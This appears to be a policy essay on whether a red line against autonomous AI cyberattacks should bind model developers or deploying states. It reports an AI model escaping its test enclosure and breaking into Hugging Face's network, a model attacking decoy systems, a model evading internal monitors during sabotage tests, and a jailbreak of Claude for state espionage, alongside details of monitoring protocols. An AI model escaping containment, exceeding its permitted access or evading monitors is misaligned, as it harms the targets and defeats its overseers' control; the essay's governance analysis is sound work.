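# Should a red line on autonomous AI cyberattacks bind model developers or deploying states?

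## What the dispute is about and who could be bound

In AI governance, a red line is a limit on what AI systems may do, or be able to do, that its supporters want to hold without exception. In March 2024, a group of AI scientists from China and the West proposed five red lines in Beijing, at the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The group included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Four of the red lines concern AI systems that copy or improve themselves, gather power, help design weapons of mass destruction, or deceive their designers and regulators. On hacking, the subject of the fifth, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI system "should be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that lead to serious financial losses or equivalent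 harm.

An autonomous cyber operation is an intrusion into, or attack on, computer systems in which an AI agent chooses and carries out the steps without a human approving each one. An AI agent is a language model wrapped in software that lets it plan, use tools, check the outcome and pick the next step. A person may still choose the target and start the operation.

The subject of the Beijing sentence is an AI system, which cannot sign a treaty, hold a licence or pay a fine. Some person, company or government has to carry the duty, and the sentence doesn't specify which. The phrase "able to" suggests the developer, since whoever trains a model largely determines its capabilities, but the reference to financial loss suggests whoever runs the model, since the loss happens only when somebody uses it against a real target.

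The statement also sets out tasks for governments and companies. Governments should require registration of models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, so that they can see the most advanced AI within their borders and stop dangerous models from spreading. National regulators should adopt globally aligned requirements, and access to global markets should depend on an international audit of a country's rules. The "onus" is on developers to show convincingly, through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that nothing they build will cross the lines. The statement has no specific provision on what a government's own hackers may use. This is a large gap for a rule about cyberattacks, because militaries and intelligence services are among the most capable attackers.

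People who have summarised the IDAIS statement disagree about whom it addresses. AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, files it as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), presents it as a call for "prohibiting the development" of such systems, which would fall on developers first. In remarks that Today in the Markets reposted from the Financial Times, Bengio wanted governments to impose the lines "in the development and deployment of AI", which would cover both developers and deployers.

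### Three parties and the law that reaches them

The developer is the organisation that trains a model and decides how to test, guard and release it. The deploying state uses an AI agent in cyber operations, through its own forces or agencies or through others acting for it. The home state has legal authority over a developer, usually because the developer has its headquarters there. One government can fill two of these roles at once. The United States is the home state of OpenAI and Anthropic, and in its March 2026 cyber strategy it promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for both network defence and disruption. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* takes that strategy as its starting point.

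A treaty binds the states that join it, and with narrow exceptions international law places no duties directly on companies. An international rule for developers therefore has to be imposed by governments, usually in the way the Chemical Weapons Convention is. Each member state promises not to make chemical weapons and to pass criminal laws that forbid anyone on its territory to make them. A chemical company is bound by those national laws. If the state never passes them, the state is in breach of the treaty, but the company may have broken no law.

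Binding developers and binding their home states overlap a good deal in practice, because both lead to a national statute. If an AI agent does harm anyway, a developer rule makes the company answer to its regulator or to a court, while a home-state rule makes the government answer to the injured state, even if the company complied with the statute. The arguments for each arrangement, and for binding the deploying state instead, need separate treatment.

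International cyber rules so far apply mostly to states. In 2015 a United Nations expert group agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. *UN Norms*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, calls that agreement the "high-water mark" of UN cyber negotiations, and a decade of further talks has added little of substance. A deploying state can accept tighter limits through an international commitment or a domestic rule, and the Just Security article recommends both. It proposes that states commit not to use highly autonomous cyber agents against nuclear command, control and communications systems, and that the United States require executive-level authorisation, with a written risk assessment, before any high-risk offensive operation with such an agent. Other governments could hold the United States to the international commitment but not to the domestic rule.

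A home state may have legal obligations even without a new treaty. Under the international duty of due diligence, a state must take reasonable steps to stop activities under its authority from seriously harming other states. Lawyers disagree about how far this duty extends to cyber operations. A separate rule, attribution, determines when a private company's act counts as the state's own.

Developers already face several kinds of constraint, which vary widely in strength. Domestic law is the strongest. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes a US export-control directive that required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own staff, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive in effect disabled both models for every customer. It involved no treaty, and no other government had a say in it.

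A contract binds only its parties, and the stronger party can often dictate the terms. A red line that exists only in one supplier's contract lasts only until the customer can turn to another supplier. Csernatoni and Pawlak recount that in February 2026 the US secretary of defense demanded unrestricted military access to Anthropic's model Claude and put a $200 million contract at stake. Anthropic refused to permit fully autonomous lethal targeting or domestic mass surveillance. The department designated the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI had a military contract within hours.

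Voluntary pledges are the third route, and most existing limits on cyber-capable models began as pledges. They usually rest on a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which a developer takes on extra duties. OpenAI sets its "Critical" cyber threshold at a model that can, without human help, either find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Anthropic made a comparable choice in April 2026 when it kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release and offered it first to organisations that maintain critical software. A company can rewrite such a pledge at will, and no outsider can enforce it unless a statute backs it.

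### Four situations

How much each rule would achieve depends on how an attack comes about. Four situations cover most of the cases in dispute:

1. The stray agent: a developer's own AI agent breaks into a system in another country, though nobody intended it.
2. The misused model: operators working for a foreign state turn a commercial model to hacking, against its developer's rules.
3. The state's own agent: a state's forces or contractors field an AI agent on purpose.
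4. The criminal user: criminals use a commercial model or an open-weight one, meaning a model whose trained parameters are published, so that anyone can run or alter it outside the developer's reach.

Stray agents were mostly hypothetical until the summer of 2026. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a July incident in which a model found new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into the live network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Booz Allen is a US defence contractor that urges heavier investment in this field, so its talk of a "critical threshold" calls for some caution. But Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, also reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means. In June, an OpenAI agent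 crossed a national border when it breached an Australian Medicare data portal. A stray agent has no deploying state, so a rule that bound only deploying states would not apply.

Misuse by a foreign state has the longest public record. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group had tricked Claude into doing an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work in an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets around the world. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Csernatoni and Pawlak add that Google has reported misuse of its Gemini assistant by state-sponsored groups from China, Iran and North Korea, and that OpenAI has reported similar patterns. Such a case involves all three parties, and their interests differ. The deploying state wants the operation, while the developer does not and is well placed to notice it, because the model runs on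 servers that the developer controls or rents. The home state may be among the targets.

The situation is different when the model is open. The Russian government-backed group APT28 used a data-mining tool against Ukrainian targets that drew on an openly available model through Hugging Face. The deploying state is as much to blame as it would be with a closed model, but the model's developer may have been unable to see the operation or stop it.

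A state that fields its own agent does so deliberately, and the American strategy suggests that such deployments will become ordinary. The Just Security article summarises a report on "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The term covers agents that can carry out operations that now take tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. The report said such agents could be feasible before the end of the decade. The developer may be a willing supplier, an unwilling one under pressure, or a state laboratory. Outsiders will often struggle to tell a state's use of its own agent from misuse. According to Booz Allen, suspected Chinese actors reportedly used autonomous capabilities against several government organisations in an Asian country in mid-August 2026. Whether that was misuse or a state's own agent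 depends on where the model came from and on what terms.

Criminal use is probably the hardest to reach through any treaty. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to commercial models. Developers can cut off a reseller's traffic at the servers it passes through, but nobody can recall an open model's parameters once they are published. The NCSC was counting AI-assisted attacks, so some of them will have had a person directing each step, and it found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses.

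Outside the stray-agent case, control is usually divided. Booz Allen argues that the risk comes from the whole system: the model, the software around it, its tools and the freedom its operator allows it. A developer may supply only the model. Binding one party therefore means assuming that it controls enough of the system to prevent the harm.

### Why the question is now practical

The scientists in Beijing wanted tests for their red lines in place before there was a meaningful risk of anyone crossing them. For hacking, little of that lead time remains. On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is its hardest test of whether a model can break in without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in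 every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of $429 and 42.6 hours. AISI had spent five months building and securing the network with a specialist firm, and the NCSC had reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it had no planted way in. The best result in April was from Claude Mythos Preview, which became the first model to complete a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts by AISI's count.

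The test conditions limit what can be inferred from the results. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), cautions that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A well-run company with a security team would be a harder target. A single break-in is also much less than the months-long campaigns the think tank had in mind.

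Even so, the result matters for deciding who should be bound. A rule for developers could now be tied to an existing rating, since OpenAI rates both models "Critical" on its own scale and AISI says its results support that rating. The disabled safeguards matter too. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round safeguards, Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests for disallowed cyber help, against 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which still leaves about one request in twelve. But the developer can remove the safeguards altogether, as can a government that obtains the model on terms that allow it, or anyone who steals the model's parameters. A duty to safeguard the public version would not cover a government customer's use of a copy without safeguards.

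But at $168 a run, states are no longer the only ones who can afford this kind of ability, so a rule for deploying states alone would cover a shrinking share of the people who could use it. For now, the developer prevents much of this wider use by controlling who has access. That will stop working once open-weight models have the same ability. On AISI's older and easier test network, they trail the leading closed models by about seven months, The Decoder reports, and a long run that cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's models cost $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the same lag held for Zero Energy, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra around the middle of 2027. But AISI has warned that its measurements of the gap do not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that closed ones made in 2026.

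## The case for binding developers

A handful of companies currently decide who may use the most capable hacking models, and with which safeguards. People who want the red line to bind developers base their case on that control. Their best-known text is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched around the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It urges governments to reach an enforceable international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to ensure that "all advanced AI providers are accountable to shared thresholds". Governments would sign the agreement, and companies would have to comply with it. The appeal contains no specific rule on hacking and does not specify what a company would have to do when it reaches a threshold. Later proposals and several statutes set out those duties in more detail.

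### Why supporters start with the companies

The number of developers is small. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with a published framework for managing severe risks, more than double the number a year earlier. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, has six members, according to its director's testimony to a congressional subcommittee, *The AI Security Landscape*. A regulator could identify every one of these firms, but not all the criminal groups, contractors and intelligence units that might use their models.

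A duty on developers also applies before an attack. The scientists behind the Beijing red lines made this argument when they met again in London in April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists Bengio, Yao and Stuart Russell among the signatories. In the full text, also published by Tsinghua, the signatories expect non-state actors "with minimal capacity" to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. Prosecution of such attackers usually comes after the damage, if at all.

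The London signatories therefore want governments and developers to set cyber capability thresholds together, in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". A model that crossed a threshold would have to be tested, and its developer might have to delay the release. The delay could be temporary, giving vetted defenders time to find and repair flaws with the model before everyone else gets access to it.

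The third part of the case is accidents, where the developer's responsibility is hardest to dispute. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy blueprint from October 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking ability. They were running with reduced safeguards, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI chose the test, lowered the safeguards and built the enclosure that failed, and no state was involved.

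A developer can also work on the cause. OpenAI later recreated the situation with decoy targets to see whether a model stuck on a hard task would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that public users get, attacked the decoys in 56 percent of the tests that simulated the original conditions. Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of failures in such tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

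The Hugging Face case exposes a weakness in the London proposal. The break-in happened before release, during the kind of testing that the signatories want to require, and OpenAI believes that its public safeguards at the time would have prevented it. A duty to test could cause more such accidents unless it also governs how companies run the tests. Supporters of a developer rule can fix this by stating explicitly that the duty starts during training.

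A third group of supporters would start with promises companies have already made. At the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and law that met in London in December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines in private. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, the organisers' account, includes a proposal that regulators focus on measuring whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. The proposal came up in the discussion of losing control of AI, and the organisers warn that none of the listed ideas had participants' full agreement. There was strong consensus on one related measure, mandatory independent testing before a model is deployed.

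The Athens participants focused less on developers when they discussed hacking itself. They discussed a ban on deploying models that can pass hidden messages to one another. They also discussed keeping sensitive national or corporate data and infrastructure away from any outside model that had not passed a security audit, which is mostly a duty for the organisations that hold the data. In its blueprint, OpenAI also spreads the burden, asking governments to require developers, companies that host models, companies that offer them to the public, and users to "secure the systems they control". OpenAI has an obvious interest in sharing the burden, but the principle is reasonable, and it still gives developers the heaviest duties during training and testing, when nobody else controls the model.

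### How the duty works, from test to consequence

Every version of the developer duty follows roughly the same sequence of a test, a threshold, safeguards, and a consequence if the safeguards are missing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that the companies' own frameworks already have this structure. OpenAI's treatment of Astra is the fullest public example.

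The test has to measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers use a version that almost never refuses, give it the best tools available, and treat the result as a lower bound on what it can do. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. According to the system card, the score may be inflated because the model had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was working on and broke in using a different one it recalled.

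OpenAI then built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert assessment, Astra built a chain of exploits that took control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a web file.

A threshold turns such results into an obligation. At OpenAI, the results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which weighs them and recommends a rating. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. If the duty were law, a public authority could set the threshold, check the company's rating, or both.

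The safeguards have to cover both malicious users and models that act without permission. A developer can guard against malicious users by training the model to refuse, running automated filters over conversations, and limiting the riskiest functions to people whose identity it has checked. It can also cut test machines off from the internet, encrypt stored copies of the model, and monitor the model's reasoning and actions as it works, in case the model acts without permission. OpenAI aims for its internal monitors to raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging suspicious activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

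If the safeguards fall short, the developer delays the model, restricts access to it, or reports to an authority, depending on the rule. A pledge and a law differ most at this last step, because under a pledge the company that would bear the cost of a delay also decides whether one is required.

### Developer duties in force and on the table

The European Union has the strictest rules in force. Its AI Act places duties on every provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk". Models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations are presumed to carry that risk. A code of practice from July 2025 describes how to comply. Every signatory must assess four risks, including "cyber offence", which covers models that enable large, sophisticated attacks by lowering the skill an attacker needs or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws. A signatory may go ahead with a model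 only if it finds the risk acceptable by criteria set in advance, and it must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model within five days.

Companies can decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but the Act's duties still bind them. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on August 2, 2026, the date given in BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and can order a model off the European market.

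California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) comes closest to the red line in its wording. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this to include a model carrying out a cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

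SB 53 allows companies to build such a model and choose their own thresholds and safeguards. A company breaks the law if it fails to publish them, departs from them, or conceals a serious incident. It must report an incident to the state within 15 days, and a violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. Because the law sets a high threshold for harm, if a stray agent broke into a system, injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage, the developer would have to report it only in special cases, such as when the model had deceived the developer to get around controls.

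New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's original version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's law. Companies must report a safety incident within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

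Three proposals in the US Congress would go further. None has become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they ask of developers before that point:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
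- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers of advanced models get approval before release.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and would add outside evaluators and liability for unintended harm. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

All three leave stronger state laws in place. But no general American statute currently stops a company from releasing a model that has crossed a cyber threshold. The government used export controls against Anthropic's models in June, but only through an emergency order to that one firm.

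The laws have already changed what companies write down. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how the company meets SB 53 and the European code, including for cyber offence risks (OpenAI, 2026). The company describes its older Preparedness Framework, which also includes practices that go beyond current law, as the foundation. The division could matter in court because California's requirement that a company follow its published framework may not cover a promise that appears only in the older document.

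### OpenAI at its own Critical threshold

The older document contains OpenAI's strongest promise about hacking. Once a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. It must then have adequate safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet decided what a Critical standard would contain, and said it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached that level. A critic complained at the time, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that the framework specified so little about how confident OpenAI had to be in its safeguards that it "isn't much of a commitment".

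OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, said that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for its model Astra. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements and let the rest continue under closer monitoring. It had already stopped some training after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, reports that the company paused its latest models' reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from trial and error, for two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Monitoring alone added about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the monitored work.

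OpenAI accepted these costs without a court order, even though it meant idling its most valuable equipment. Supporters of a developer duty can fairly cite August 2026 as proof that a threshold can be more than public relations and can slow a leading laboratory down.

The order of events is less reassuring, because OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28, before it formally rated Astra as Critical on September 1. It released the model on September 3. By the time the condition for a halt was officially met, OpenAI had written the missing standard and was satisfied that Astra's safeguards were good enough. The framework's full halt therefore never happened, although large parts of the work did stop. The promised update was also late. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the framework in mid-August, after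 the first warning.

OpenAI's leadership made the final decision that the safeguards were sufficient, based on an internal report that the public can read only in summary. The decision may well have been right, but some of the evidence pointed the other way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out sabotage. Under a legal duty, somebody outside the company would have weighed those findings against the improvements elsewhere.

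The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. The clause is understandable, since a company gains little by holding back a capability that anyone can buy from a rival, but it makes each company's promise depend partly on its least careful competitor. This is probably the best argument for the Global Call's demand that all providers be held to shared thresholds, because a company can keep a difficult promise for longer if its rivals have to keep the same one.

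### Defenders need the same ability

Security teams find flaws the same way attackers do, and often have to build a working exploit to show that a flaw matters. A rule that makes developers withhold the best hacking models could leave hospitals and power companies with weaker tools than their attackers. On August 27, 2026, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and more than 100 other organisations published an open letter on the danger of AI attacks. The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) reports that the signatories want laboratories to provide their best models to organisations such as hospitals and infrastructure operators.

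Supporters of a developer duty reply that the duty can distinguish between users. OpenAI offers approved defenders a version of its models with looser restrictions, under a programme called Daybreak Blue. The system card shows how much difference this makes:

| What users ask Astra to do | Completed with standard access | Completed with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Build a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
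| Simulate an attack on a system with permission | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Even approved users have limited access. Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5 percent of a separate set of arbitrary hacking requests, many of them outside the programme's purpose. The signatories of the August letter seem to accept this kind of gatekeeping, since the German broadcaster DW quotes them urging governments to "expedite the expansion of trusted access programs".

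The reply works well for defenders who get advanced access, but the table shows how much the others lose. A small company's security engineer with an ordinary account, for example, can hardly use Astra to prove that a flaw is dangerous. At first OpenAI gave advanced access only to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards may mistakenly block legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. The developer also decides who counts as a defender, so a hospital in a country with poor relations with the developer's home state may wait a long time for approval.

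The duty still falls on developers. If a government finds the access list too short, it can require the developer to lengthen it. The London signatories already ask developers both to restrict dangerous functions and to give validated defenders early access.

### Open-weight and foreign models

The developer of a closed model can keep meeting its duty after release by watching for misuse, closing accounts and tightening filters. With an open-weight model, its only chance to do so is before release, because users can train the refusals out of their own copies. Misuse of open-weight models is also harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, a summary of the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*.

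The same duty is much harsher for an open-weight developer. If a model above the threshold needs identity checks and live monitoring, nobody can publish its parameters and still comply, so the threshold becomes a ban on open release. The London signatories come close to accepting this when they call delay "particularly important" for open-weight models, whose release is irreversible. They also suggest removing dangerous material from the training data for biological risks, but suggest nothing similar for hacking, probably because hacking skill grows out of ordinary programming skill, which every developer wants its models to have.

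Such a ban would need to work in the countries where open-weight developers are based, and the leading ones are mostly in China. Other governments have some influence over these developers because they control access to their own markets. The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever the provider is based. It exempts open-source models from some paperwork, unless they carry systemic risk. In Beijing, IDAIS proposed a global version of this approach, which would tie market access to an audit of each country's rules.

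Market access matters to a company that wants European customers, but much less to a criminal who downloads a file from a server in a third country. A lasting solution would need the Chinese government to place the same duty on its own companies. The London statement singles out the United States and China as having a particular responsibility to coordinate. Prominent Chinese scientists signed it, but not on behalf of the Chinese government.

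The case for binding developers began from how few there are, so growth in their number is a further difficulty. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which systems get built becomes less feasible as more organisations learn to build them, and that such control obstructs good uses along with bad ones. They recommended preparing society for capabilities that will spread anyway, alongside controls on developers.

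The best reply to these objections is that the duty would at least delay attackers. If open models keep trailing the best closed ones by about seven months, a rule that covers only the leading closed developers gives defenders roughly half a year with each new level of ability before attackers can use it without supervision. OpenAI calls this period the "defender's window". In that time, defenders could repair many flaws in widely used software, but a water company could not come close to replacing its ageing control systems. The rule would be most useful if governments paid for repairs during the delay, a cost that no developer duty covers.

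### States that build or commission their own

A government with money and engineers does not need a commercial supplier of AI models. Intelligence agencies from five English-speaking countries warned that devastating AI attacks were months away. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, then said in the centre's *AI models capable of devastating attacks on governments and business months away* that China or other states could be developing models "just as advanced" as Anthropic's. She was describing a possibility, but even that weakens the case for a rule that depends on companies.

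Supporters have a partial answer. A state laboratory or defence contractor that trains a model is also a developer, and an international rule could cover it just as it would cover OpenAI. Training a leading model also takes computing power and staff that few governments have assembled outside private industry, so most states will probably buy, adapt or steal a commercial model before they can match one. A duty on developers is useful against theft, even by a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI now encrypts stored copies of Astra and restricts access to them, and a legal duty could require every leading developer to do the same.

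The answer is weaker for a government that buys openly or trains its own model. It would have to impose the duty on its own laboratory, test the result, and then punish itself for a breach. The Athens participants expected governments and companies to plead national security, and a legislature can easily write such an exception, as SB 53 does for lawful federal activity. The London statement avoids the problem by addressing only malicious non-state actors, which its footnote defines as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities. That limit may have made it easier for Chinese and Western scientists to sign the same statement. But a government could adopt every measure the statement lists, hold its companies to each one, and still send an autonomous agent into a neighbour's power grid without breaking any of them.

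## The case for binding the states that deploy

Governments carried out the most damaging cyber operations on the public record. In 2017 a self-spreading program called NotPetya, which US prosecutors later traced to Russian military intelligence, did an estimated $10 billion of damage across 65 countries. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, list it among eleven operations that governments or large security firms have publicly blamed on states. Others on the list cut power in Kyiv for an hour and tried to disable the safety systems of a Saudi petrochemical plant. These attacks predate capable AI agents. But NotPetya spread between victims without an operator and had no built-in way to stop, so it suggests how a government's autonomous agent could go wrong.

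Supporters of a rule for deploying states want to control the decision to attack. A model capable of shutting down a power grid can exist for years without doing harm, until someone uses it to attack one. The rule would apply to a government that did so wherever it got the model, including from an open-weight download, theft or its own laboratory. It would therefore cover the government buyers and builders that a developer rule can hardly reach. It would also avoid most conflicts with defensive work, because a hospital's security team may need to build a working exploit but has no reason to attack another country's grid.

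Binding deploying states also takes fewer legal steps, because a treaty can bind a government without waiting for a national statute. The UN Charter already restricts when a state may use force, and the law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilian objects with any weapon. Nayak and colleagues add that a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, such as a military cyber command, whether a person or a machine carried out the act. A red line for deploying states would tighten duties that governments already have.

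### Who decides to launch an attack

*Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026 by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, contains the most specific proposals for such a rule between the United States and China. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wrote it with Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Both took part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

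Sisson argues that humans should keep sole authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems, or on its strategically important infrastructure. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) explains that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall into someone else's hands, and the country under attack might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered it.

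Jiang wants explicit bans on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and on autonomous attacks against nuclear command systems, as well as protections for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare.

The two proposals differ on what an agent may do after a person launches an attack. Sisson's rule would let an officer approve an attack and leave the agent to choose every later step, which would still be an autonomous cyber operation. Jiang's ban seems to forbid that, at least against nuclear command systems. Militaries would find Sisson's rule easier to accept, and it does guard against attacks that nobody chose to start. But it does much less to stop an agent from doing something its operators did not intend after they launch it. When the target is a nuclear command system, the agent probably should not have that much discretion.

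Jiang also asks the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the phrase to justify different degrees of autonomy. The American and Chinese teams in the dialogue had this problem too, and according to Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, they decided that each should compile a glossary so they could tell what the other side meant. In a cyber operation, "control" could mean approving the target, approving each step, or monitoring the agent with a way to stop it, and a commander might approve the target without doing either of the other two.

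Jiang's last proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Over a hotline, the first government could explain that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

Experience with the existing military hotline between the United States and China gives reason to doubt that a hotline would bring a quick response in a crisis. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused American calls after a suspected spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Freeman expects that nobody in the Chinese system will want to talk until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which "may take days if not longer".

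A strict rule could also discourage governments from using the hotline. A government that calls to say its agent has escaped identifies itself as the source, and may be admitting that it owes compensation. Negotiators could reduce this deterrent by lowering the compensation a state owes if it gives prompt warning.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed the Sisson and Jiang proposals. The two governments have clearly agreed on human control only once, in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement does not mention cyberattacks.

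Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, dates the last official US-China dialogue on AI to May 2024. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new one when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

Xi then visited Washington in September. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, compares the two governments' accounts of that summit. The Chinese account includes the statement that "AI must be kept under human control". The American account, which uses the administration's preferred term "super intelligence" (SI), records an agreement to hold a dialogue on SI and set up a channel for reporting SI incidents.

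China's official list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes the dialogue and the channel but no pledge on human control. According to the list, the two militaries also intend to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Together, the channel and the memorandum come close to Jiang's hotline.

Lonergan notes that these arrangements have no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development. She therefore treats them as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and accidents less likely to escalate. They could help two governments manage an incident, but neither government has promised to give up any kind of attack.

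The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes narrower wording from the same interview, that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The difference matters for hacking because a quiet intrusion into a power company's network might count as a military decision but would hardly count as a major military action.

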